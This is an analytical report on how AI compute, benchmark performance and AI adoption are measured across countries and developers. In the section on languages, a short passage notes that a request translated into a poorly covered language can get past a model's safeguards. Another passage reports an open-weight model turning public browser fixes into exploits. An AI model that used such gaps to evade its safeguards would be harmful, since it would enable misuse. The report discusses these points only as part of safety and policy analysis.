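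The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data more carefully. It told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems, and it left China out of a chart of planned construction for lack of information. *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, used the dataset less carefully. It gave the United States 39.7 million H100e, about 47 times the total for systems in operation, so it must have included planned systems. The dataset lists 20 million H100e for a rumoured Meta campus that Epoch AI itself rated "unlikely", so this one campus may account for half of the American total.

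The data support the narrower claim that, among the large AI systems researchers could identify in March 2025, those located in the United States had about 75% of the peak performance and those in China about 15%. These shares are a reasonable estimate for AI supercomputers worldwide, with a wide margin of error for China.

The claim is out of date as of late 2026. Epoch AI now labels the dataset "deprecated". In October 2026 it published a new estimate based on customs records and domestic production, which is listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*. By this estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The rest of the world therefore has about 18%, nearly twice what the older figures implied.

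The 10% for China fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's estimates of chip smuggling. Chinese companies openly owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000. Together they make up about 8% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then. Over the full range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, the share runs from 6% to 13%.

### Counting cloud regions

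*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) uses a different method, a census of public cloud services, which rent computers to any paying customer. It covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Each company groups its data centres into "cloud regions" and tells customers which chips each region offers. In October 2023 the researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries and territories. They recorded whether each region offered Nvidia's H100 (launched in 2023), A100 (2020) or V100 (2017).

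On this count, China had the most regions offering such chips, with 27. The United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52 combined. The American regions had better hardware, however. Eight of them offered the H100, which was otherwise available in only one region, in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three classes by their best chip:

- **Compute North:** the 17 places with A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training AI models.
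- **Compute South:** the 13 places with nothing newer than the V100, which is better suited to running finished models.
- **Compute Desert:** every other country, with no AI chips in the public cloud regions that the researchers counted.

The names match the usual division between North and South fairly well, but India is in the Compute North and Switzerland is in the Compute South.

The purpose was to find out which governments could regulate AI through the data centres on their territory. A country in the Compute North could, for example, require an audit before a developer starts training there. A country in the Compute South could decide which finished systems may run on local machines. A country in the Compute Desert could not use public cloud companies to do either.

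The main weakness of the census is that it doesn't count chips, so a region with a few hundred A100s scores the same as one with tens of thousands. Cloud companies keep those quantities secret, but the experts the researchers interviewed generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip. The census also leaves out Google's TPUs and private clusters such as Meta's.

*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* describes how the OECD worked with the Oxford researchers to turn the census into a regular statistic. The method covers nine providers, which receive over 70% of global spending on public cloud services according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. The OECD's current online version collects the data automatically and uses smaller units called availability zones. It sorts chips into four tiers: chips that can train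 models, chips that can adapt existing models, chips that can only run them, and chips unsuited to AI. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip, so the statistic still doesn't show how many chips a zone has.

A later Oxford count found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which could train AI. The first census found only 17 countries able to train AI, but it covered six providers and the later one covered nine, so part of the increase may come from the added providers.

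### The World Bank's shares by income

A common statistic about poorer countries comes from the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's population and 15% of its economic output, but only 1% of its supercomputing capacity. High-income countries have 97%. The United States has 4% of the population and about half of the capacity, roughly 600 times as much per person as those middle-income countries.

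These figures come from the June 2025 TOP500 list, so they describe supercomputers in general. Owners choose whether to submit a system, and Pilz and colleagues note that Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022. The World Bank itself calls China's 2% a likely underestimate. The list also ranks machines by how fast they solve equations with 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses 16-bit or shorter ones. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score similarly on the TOP500 test, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic.

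Commercial AI data centres can therefore be missing from the list. The World Bank does not name Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent AI chips, among the middle-income countries with a system on the list. The 1% is good evidence that these countries have few large scientific machines, but much weaker evidence of how much AI compute they have.

The World Bank also gives shares of co-location capacity, which is space in data centres where customers install their own equipment. It measures this capacity in megawatts. High-income countries have 77% of it, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Low- and middle-income countries excluding China have 16% of this capacity, compared with 1% of supercomputing. But most of the equipment may have nothing to do with AI, and the figures exclude the sites that cloud companies build for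 themselves.

| What is counted | United States | China | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of identified AI systems, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 90% |
| AI compute by destination since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 82% |
| TOP500 performance, June 2025 | 50% | 2% | 52% |
| Public cloud regions with AI chips, October 2023 | 22% | 27% | 49% |
| Co-location capacity, June 2025 | 39% | 7% | 46% |

Only the first two rows contain estimates of the amount of AI compute, so they are the best evidence of how concentrated it is. The other rows are useful for narrower questions.

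### Three levels of control

All of these counts go by territory. In a later paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three things that people tend to mix up when they say a country "has" compute: how much is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of those that supply the chips.

The second level matters because a government can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over buildings at home. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value. The paper could not identify an operator for another 36% of the value, and the American share is 75% if those projects are left out. Chinese companies operated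 5% by value, which is probably too low because information about them is scarce.

The United States looks stronger at each level. About 72% of AI compute is on its territory. If American companies also run about half of the compute outside the United States and China, they operate around 81% of the total. This figure is rough because it applies a result about all kinds of data centres to AI chips. American chip designers supplied about 97% of the compute that the five big sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and Huawei supplied the rest.

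### The United Arab Emirates at each level

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three cloud regions in the 2023 census, but none had the AI chips the researchers looked for, so the country was placed in the Compute Desert. CNAS now lists an operational "Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud" with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If these are about as fast as the GB200, they amount to roughly 10,000 H100e.

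This compute counts as the UAE's by territory. The country's courts and regulators have authority over the site, and government data can stay in the emirate. The original census would still have missed it because the cloud provider, Oracle, was not among the six companies. The OECD's online version doesn't include Oracle yet either.

The answer at the second level is mixed. CNAS names an Abu Dhabi government department as the owner and Oracle as the operator, and the local company G42 provides some of the underlying infrastructure. Whether the site counts as Emirati or American depends on whether ownership or operation matters more. Operation can matter a good deal in law, because the US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement seek a warrant for data that an American company holds, wherever the data centre is.

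The chips are American, so the UAE would need US permission to buy more if Washington restricted exports. Few governments avoid this dependence. CNAS tracks 185 "sovereign" AI projects worldwide, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of those that involve infrastructure.

The gap between the levels could become very large. Epoch AI's old dataset includes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it and run it with several American companies. Epoch AI's very rough guess for its size in 2030 is 20 million H100e, as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If that happened, the UAE would rank near the top of any list by territory, while much of the computing would probably serve American companies.

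### Choosing a count for the question

Territory is the best starting point for assessing jurisdiction, because a state can inspect buildings and enforce its rules much more easily on its own soil than abroad. A count by territory should still be read alongside the nationality of the operators, because two governments may claim authority over the same site. The cloud census shows whether a country hosts suitable chips, which may be enough to tell whether it could require audits before training. Working out how much of the world's training such a rule would affect requires an estimate like Epoch AI's 72%.

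The nationality of operators and chip designers is a better guide to dependence than the location of data centres, because a country depends on whoever could withdraw the service or the chips. An operator could suspend a service within hours. A ban on chip exports would act more slowly, since it mainly stops a country from expanding or replacing what it has, and the chips already installed would probably go on working for years. The UAE is exposed to both risks, while a country that runs its own data centres with Nvidia chips is mostly exposed to export bans.

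Access is the hardest to measure, and none of the three levels captures it well. A developer in a country with no AI chips can often rent them abroad. Some experts interviewed for the Oxford census said developers could usually send training work to American cloud regions without losing much performance. Location matters more for services that must respond instantly, such as voice assistants, and for data that may not legally leave the country. According to Epoch AI, even Chinese customers could generally rent chips outside China under the US export controls in force in April 2026, though a US rule in November capped the amount.

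For most poor countries, price is probably the bigger obstacle. The World Bank reports that Amazon charged $98 an hour for a virtual machine with H100 chips and less than half a cent for its cheapest ordinary one. Spending is therefore a better sign of access than the location of data centres. In 2023, high-income countries bought about 84% of American cloud exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2%, and low-income countries a share that rounded to zero. These figures cover all cloud services and equal only 4% of the three big providers' revenue, so they may miss a lot of foreign use. No public dataset yet shows how much AI compute the people and companies of each country use.

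## The best benchmark score and the differences beneath it

Compute matters mostly because of what developers build with it, which surveys usually summarize with test scores. The first chart in the United Nations panel's report plots the best published score over time on each of three difficult tests. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, and on FrontierMath from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

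The gains in the best benchmark score are real, but a line charting them over time joins record scores from different companies. It therefore doesn't show how quickly any one company improved, or how good the model on a hospital's computers is.

### What the three tests ask

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the hardest part of a set of 448. According to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page from a public collection of AI tests, experts with PhD-level knowledge of the subject get 65% right. OpenAI's o1 exceeded that score in December 2024.

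FrontierMath consists of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days. A model can run Python code while it works and submits its answer as a short program. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) explains that even a nearly correct solution gets no credit. The panel's chart covers Tiers 1–3 and leaves out Tier 4, the hardest problems.

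Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they created the test because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organizers considered a question only if several leading models of the time got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. The first scores were therefore bound to be low. A test built this way is good for measuring later progress, but it is a poor measure of how much the earlier models knew.

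FrontierMath's starting point is doubtful for a different reason. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A model that solved a problem whose stored answer was wrong would have received no credit for it, so results from before and after the update are not strictly comparable. In Epoch AI's older results, the best model released by the end of January 2025 scored 11%, whereas the panel shows 19% for that month. Rescoring on the corrected problems might explain the difference.

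### One line, several companies

Within about seven months, four companies in turn held the highest GPQA Diamond score recorded by Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% in December 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80% in February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 84% in March and xAI's Grok 4 87% in July.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one number, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI lists thirteen models that held the record in turn between September 2024 and June 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The record rose by about 14 points a year, but no company moved along that line. Taking each developer's best model at two dates gives very different rates of progress:

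| Developer | Best ECI score by end of November 2025 | By end of July 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |
| OpenAI | 150.3 | 161.7 | 11.4 |
| Moonshot (China) | 146.1 | 157.3 | 11.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 154.6 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 145.0 | 154.4 | 9.4 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 154.3 | 21.3 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 153.9 | 7.0 |
| Mistral (France) | 135.3 | 142.5 | 7.2 |
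| **Record** | **153.1** | **162.5** | **9.4** |

Google DeepMind held the record in November 2025 but barely improved on it over the next eight months. Meta's score rose more than twice as much as the record did, though Meta never held the record. Mistral finished 20 points below the top score, roughly level with o1's score in December 2024.

Small differences in the table mean little. Epoch's 90% ranges for the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, overlap almost completely. Epoch also re-estimates old scores as new results come in. In its May 2026 figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points, enough to have taken the record that February. The later figures put it at 154.6, too low to have ever led, which is partly why Google's gain in the table is small.

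The order of the companies also depends on the test. In Epoch AI's results up to September 2025, GPT-5 solved 25% of FrontierMath, while the best model from any other company, Grok 4, solved 12%. On GPQA Diamond, Grok 4 was slightly ahead, 87% to 85%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. GPT-5 may have been better at mathematics, but the scores alone aren't enough to rule out that this access helped.

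One model can have several scores on the same benchmark. Epoch's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond range from 66% to 80%, probably because some runs allowed more reasoning. Longer reasoning uses more compute, so a customer who pays for the cheapest setting probably won't get the performance shown in the chart.

### Models without a published score

A model can't appear on a line of published scores until somebody publishes its score. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, dated May 2026, has the label "Unreleased" and no index score. The United Nations panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds.

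The best score also depends on whose publications count. The panel's top score on Humanity's Last Exam was 45%, on a chart that ran to spring 2026. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a ranking compiled at about the same time, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7%. Scale Labs, which helped create the test, still listed a top score of only 54.8% in November. These sources may have tested different models under different conditions. Web search, for example, could help a model a good deal, so the organizers removed questions that were easy to look up.

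The best published score is therefore closer to a lower bound on what the best AI can do than to a measurement of it. It is also far above the typical score. Scale's November list had 55 entries, many of them older models, and the median score was 14%.

### Four months behind, or eight

Gaps between developers are easier to picture in months than in index points. To calculate a lag, a researcher finds when the leaders first reached the trailing model's score.

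People often compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when the estimate was around three months.

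Open models do worse on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months on a test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly. The UK government's AI institute found a gap of 4–7 months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Comparisons between China and the United States give a similar spread. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April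 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind.

Epoch's index gives almost the same result as the American agency, which might seem to have a reason to play down a Chinese rival. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on its release in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5 first took the record past that level in August 2025. Epoch's uncertainty range for the model is consistent with a gap of about five to ten months.

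The lower estimates mostly come from other models. Four days before DeepSeek's release, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, another open-weight Chinese model, which scored 151.0. The record passed that level in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind. China's lag that week was therefore either five or eight months, depending on which company's model is used. A national lag also compares highest scores, so it has the same weakness as the panel's chart.

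A measure of how far a model lags in capability also omits other differences that matter to a buyer. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in security and cost as well as performance. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, likewise covers capabilities, security and safeguards separately.

### How often models guess

Models with similar scores can differ considerably in how they handle questions they can't answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall and hallucination, the tendency to present false statements as facts. One way to calculate a hallucination rate is to divide a model's wrong guesses by all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it didn't know.

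The denominator matters here too, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess on. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 40, giving 24 wrong answers. Model B answers 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 30% of the other 80, which also gives 24. B has half the hallucination rate but misleads its users just as often, and it is much less useful. Readers need to consider the rate together with the number of correct answers.

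On Humanity's Last Exam, Scale Labs asks each model how confident it is in its answer and compares that with how often the model is right. A model that reports 50% confidence should be right about half the time. In November 2026, the second and third models on the list were almost tied, with 46.5% and 46.4% of answers correct, but their calibration errors, which measure how far confidence and accuracy differ, were 20 and 51 points. The two would look equal on a chart of best scores, though a doctor or a pupil would have far more reason to trust the second model's stated confidence than the third's.

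### Notable models by country

Breakdowns of AI development by country usually count models instead of comparing them. The United Nations panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 of the 107 notable models in 2025 (55%), Chinese institutions 35 (33%) and institutions in the rest of the world 13 (12%). Private companies produced 91% of the notable models.

Whoever keeps a list of "notable" models decides what counts as notable. Databases commonly include a model if it set a record on a recognized test, has many citations or users, or is historically important. Such a list leaves out most released models. It also gives a narrow scientific model the same weight as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and a company that releases five versions in a year can count five times.

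The count makes China look stronger than the highest-score record does. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, so China's share of that record is zero. The count is more realistic for a user choosing among models a few months old, since many good Chinese models are available. The highest-score record is a better guide to who gets new abilities first.

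Nationality can also be ambiguous. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. One Epoch table lists the United Kingdom first in its country entry for Gemini 3 Pro, while another lists only the United States. If Britain got some of the credit for Google's records, the frontier would no longer be purely American. Neither label shows where people use the models, which varies for other reasons.

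### The same model in different languages

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the United Nations panel finds that AI development and testing cover only a small fraction of them. It cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations to be meaningfully included in AI systems. The gap therefore results partly from where developers and researchers have chosen to invest.

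The panel's chart has no separate line for any language. A model with 95% on GPQA Diamond might do nearly as well in Spanish and much worse in Hausa, and nobody could tell from the chart. A simple calculation with invented scores shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fifth of a clinic's patients write in English and the rest in a local language. Model A answers 90% of health questions correctly in English and 60% in the local language. Model B manages 82% and 75%. The clinic's patients would get these shares of correct answers:

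Model A: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

Model B: 0.2 × 82% + 0.8 × 75% ≈ 76%

A wins on an English leaderboard by 8 points and loses at the clinic by 10.

According to the panel, current models also produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resourced languages, those with little machine-readable text, than in English. The finding does not quantify the difference, which could vary a lot between models. One likely cause is that developers do much of their safety training and testing in English.

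Averages across languages are a poor guide to this problem. A person looking for help with a crime can translate the request into whichever language gets past the safeguards, so for deliberate misuse a model is about as safe as it is in the language where its safeguards are weakest. An ordinary user who speaks only a poorly covered language gets the weaker protection every time, including when asking about a child's fever or a suicidal friend.

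### When one model is enough

The best argument for highest-score charts is that a dangerous ability matters as soon as any model has it. If one system can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the danger remains even if fifty others can't. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It notes that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. An average over all models would have hidden that possibility. Laws that attach special duties to the largest models rest on similar reasoning.

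The lag of open models strengthens the argument, because an ability that appears first in a closed model will probably be available for download within a year. Epoch AI reports a recent case in which Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so attackers could have used the flaws before browsers were updated. GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, with a score that closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier. A security agency can therefore use the best closed-model score as an early warning of what open models will probably soon be able to do.

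But the panel's three lines are not well suited to that job. Science questions and mathematics problems test knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to break into a network. The general index would also have given the wrong warning time, because open models trail closed ones by four months overall but by longer in cyber capabilities. And an agency that watches only published scores will learn late about an ability a developer has kept to itself. A separate record for each dangerous skill would serve the agency better, with one line for closed models and another for models anyone can download.

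### Choosing a model for a clinic or a school

A health ministry, by contrast, will use one model or perhaps a few, and a record set by a model it can't afford or obtain doesn't help its patients. It needs to know how often its own system will be wrong on its own questions, at the setting it can pay for.

The top scores no longer separate the leading models well. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in September 2026 with 95.45%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and xAI's Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The test has 198 questions, so first and third place were about one and a half questions apart. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

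High scores on hard questions don't guarantee competence on easy ones. Bengio and colleagues describe AI performance as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle with some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. A hospital that wants a model to count pills in photographs should test it on that task.

A ministry may have good reasons to choose a model with a lower score. The United Nations panel points out that an open-weight model lets sensitive data stay local and that its producer can't withdraw access. For medical records, that could matter more than 8 index points. But the ministry would take over work that a closed developer normally does, such as monitoring for misuse.

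The setting in which a model is used can matter as much as the model itself. The panel describes how AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Together with an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment, the screening saved the sight of thousands. Without that network, even a more accurate model that detected more disease would have prevented less blindness.

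For a school system, the rate of wrong guesses probably matters more than the top score, because pupils often ask about things they can't check. A school could write a hundred questions from its own curriculum, in the languages its pupils use, including some that have no answer, and count wrong answers separately from "I don't know" replies. This would cost little and be more informative for the school than any of the panel's three lines.

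The school or ministry should also keep the questions private and reuse them. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year after March 2023, while no model since has led for much more than three months. A ministry that takes a year to choose a supplier will almost certainly sign a contract for a model that has lost its lead, and the supplier may replace that model before the contract ends.

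## A billion users: adoption country by country

Most people who use AI choose a chatbot for themselves. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* estimated in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In July, the United Nations panel gave a figure of over a billion.

OpenAI had reported 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in the summer of 2025, so the February figure is probably that one company's count, already half a year old by then. The panel's figure covers conversational AI in general, so the difference between the two does not show that 300 million people took up AI in those five months.

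Companies usually count accounts that were active in the past seven days. Someone with separate work and private accounts can be counted twice, and a family that shares an account is counted once. Adding ChatGPT's users to those of Google's Gemini double-counts everyone who uses both. Developers usually don't count people who use their models only through another company's product, such as a bank's help desk.

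A total also depends on the period over which use is counted. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counts more than 1.2 billion people who have used AI tools, including anyone who tried one only once.

Adoption rates offer another check on the billion. *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* (Goron) reports Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so that comes to roughly a billion users. The match is a little surprising, because Microsoft counts anyone who used AI during the quarter, which should give a higher number than a weekly count. Microsoft's estimate leaves out children and people over 64, which partly explains the match, and it probably misses many users in China.

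### How Microsoft estimates a country's rate

Microsoft can't observe everyone who uses AI, so it starts with people who use Windows computers and scales up. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile factor

The first term comes from anonymized records of visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded computer use in a month, since those people may do most of their browsing elsewhere. The second term adjusts for people who have no computer or tablet. The third adds phone users, assuming that AI use divides between phones and computers as other web traffic does. The researchers then subtract an estimate of the number of people who use AI on both.

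Many Windows users, particularly in parts of Europe, refuse to share their data. Where the share who agree is below the world average, Microsoft mixes the country's own figure with the global one. Suppose 40% of the observed Windows users in a country use AI, the global figure is 20%, and people there agree to share data half as often as the world average. Microsoft would then use

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

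This keeps a small, odd sample from producing an extreme result, but it also makes countries look more alike than they may be.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers 147 economies but gives 36 of them only a regional estimate, because they have small populations or too little data. Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa, has the same 10.1% as Togo, Mali and nine others, so that number should not be cited as evidence about Nigeria in particular.

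The United Arab Emirates had the highest adoption rate in the second quarter of 2026, at 73.3%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%. Cambodia had the lowest in the first quarter, at 5.7%. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* ranks the United States 21st at 33.0%, just ahead of Denmark at 32.4%. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes a significant divide between urban and rural counties.

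China's figure is among the least reliable. Its rate rose by only 0.1 points in the first quarter, to 16.4%, while the world's rose by 1.5. Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. The services behind the estimate include DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE Bot but not Doubao, a very popular chatbot from ByteDance. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, Microsoft plans to widen the measure in its next report and expects this to raise China's rate. China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so every 10 points added to its rate would add almost 2 points to the world rate, or about 100 million users.

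### Whether the gap between North and South is growing

Microsoft reports that the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South keeps widening. It grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, when the rates were 28.8% and 16.2%. But the ratio between the two rates barely changed, going from 1.75 to 1.78. Use grew at almost the same relative speed in both groups, so the North gained more points because it started higher.

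Much of the gap comes from internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter rates by these shares gives adoption rates of about 31% among internet users in the North and 23% in the South, a smaller gap.

In some poor countries, people who are online seem to be keen users of AI. Misra and colleagues estimated that 12% of working-age Zambians used AI in mid-2025, but 34% of those with internet access did. The rate for all working-age Americans was 26.3%. The 34% figure calls for some caution because Microsoft's correction for devices has a built-in minimum, which keeps estimates for countries with very few computers from falling near zero, and because dividing by a small online population magnifies any error.

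### Counting conversations instead of people

Anthropic and OpenAI publish country data on how much people use their own chatbots. A programmer who talks to Claude all day therefore adds far more to a country's total than someone who asks it for a recipe once a month, whereas Microsoft counts each of them as one user.

Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means that the two shares are equal. Dividing each of Microsoft's rates by the world rate puts them on a similar scale. The table compares Anthropic's figures for August 2025, from its September 2025 *Economic Index* report, with Microsoft's for the first half of that year.

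| | Microsoft (world rate = 1) | Anthropic (expected use = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| United States | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| India | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Indonesia | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Nigeria (regional estimate for Microsoft) | 0.6 | 0.2 |

India is close to average in Microsoft's data and far below it in Anthropic's. Both can be right, because many Indians may use a free chatbot now and then while relatively few use Claude heavily. Anthropic's figure would be more useful to a company deciding where to open an office, and Microsoft's to a government planning lessons in safe chatbot use. The two sources also differ on Israel, which led Anthropic's index but was only 12th in Microsoft's ranking for the second half of 2025.

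OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person in 2025, using a sample of messages from consumer accounts. It publishes the ranking but not the per-person figures, so the country in tenth place might send almost as many messages per person as the one in ninth, or only half as many.

Each company's data also leave out much of what other companies' customers do. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its chatbot in China or Russia. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* found that DeepSeek was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and was growing in Africa. A country where people switch from ChatGPT to DeepSeek would fall in OpenAI's ranking even if they used AI more. Office workers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Copilot don't appear in the ranking either, because they aren't ChatGPT customers.

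### How exposed each economy is

Usage figures show where people have taken up AI. Economists also estimate exposure, which is how much of a country's work AI could speed up. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for 141 countries.

They began with exposure scores for occupations from the International Labour Organization (ILO). ILO researchers had asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, drawn from Polish data on what each job involves. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on them then scored the remaining tasks. Murugan and colleagues averaged the scores into 40 groups of occupations and weighted each group by the number of people who work in it:

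national exposure = Σ (workers in group × exposure of group) / total workers

If half of a country's workers are farmers with a score of 0.1 and half are clerks with a score of 0.5, the country scores 0.3. If a quarter of the farmers became clerks, it would score 0.35 without any change in AI.

Luxembourg, with its large finance industry, has the highest score at 0.37. Burundi has the lowest at 0.14, mostly because so many people there are subsistence farmers. The share of white-collar workers accounts for 91% of the variation in scores between countries. White-collar workers make up 61% of the workforce in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

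Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with suitable data, because more of them do office and sales work. In India and Pakistan, men are more exposed, because women there are more likely to work on farms or in household businesses.

The method assumes that a job is equally exposed to AI in every country. An accountant in a paperless office in Copenhagen and one who keeps handwritten ledgers in Bujumbura get the same score, even though AI could do much less for the second today. The ILO data were also not detailed enough to score China, Canada or Saudi Arabia.

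Murugan and colleagues then checked whether exposure predicts use. They could match their scores with 114 countries in Anthropic's data, 88 in OpenAI's and 106 in Microsoft's.

| Source of usage data | Countries matched | Variation explained by exposure | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 114 | 77% | 12 times as much Claude use per person for each extra 0.10 of exposure |
| OpenAI | 88 | 81% | Average percentile of 86.5 for the most exposed fifth of countries, 14.9 for the least exposed |
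| Microsoft | 106 | 61% | About 20 more users per 100 people for each extra 0.10 of exposure |

Claude use varies much more with exposure than Microsoft's rate does. An increase from 10% to 30% of people would be threefold, compared with twelvefold for Claude use. This is consistent with Microsoft's rate counting people and the Claude measure counting activity. Microsoft also mixes global and regional averages into its figures, which probably narrows their range. About two dozen of the countries with an exposure score have only a regional figure from Microsoft, so including them compares a country's score with a regional average.

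Exposure scores match AI use across countries, but income and the share of white-collar workers predict use just as well. Once Murugan and colleagues included both, adding exposure explained almost nothing more. The exposure score mostly identifies rich countries with many office workers, and those countries use more AI.

The relationship between exposure and AI use can be loose. The United Arab Emirates has an exposure score of about 0.28, below the American 0.32, but people there use AI at more than twice the American rate.

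### The United States and Denmark

Rates of AI use in the United States and Denmark differ by less than a percentage point in Microsoft's data, and both countries have exposure scores of about 0.32. Yet the United Nations panel contrasts employment losses among young American workers with effects close to zero in Denmark. This suggests that use and exposure alone do not determine how AI affects jobs.

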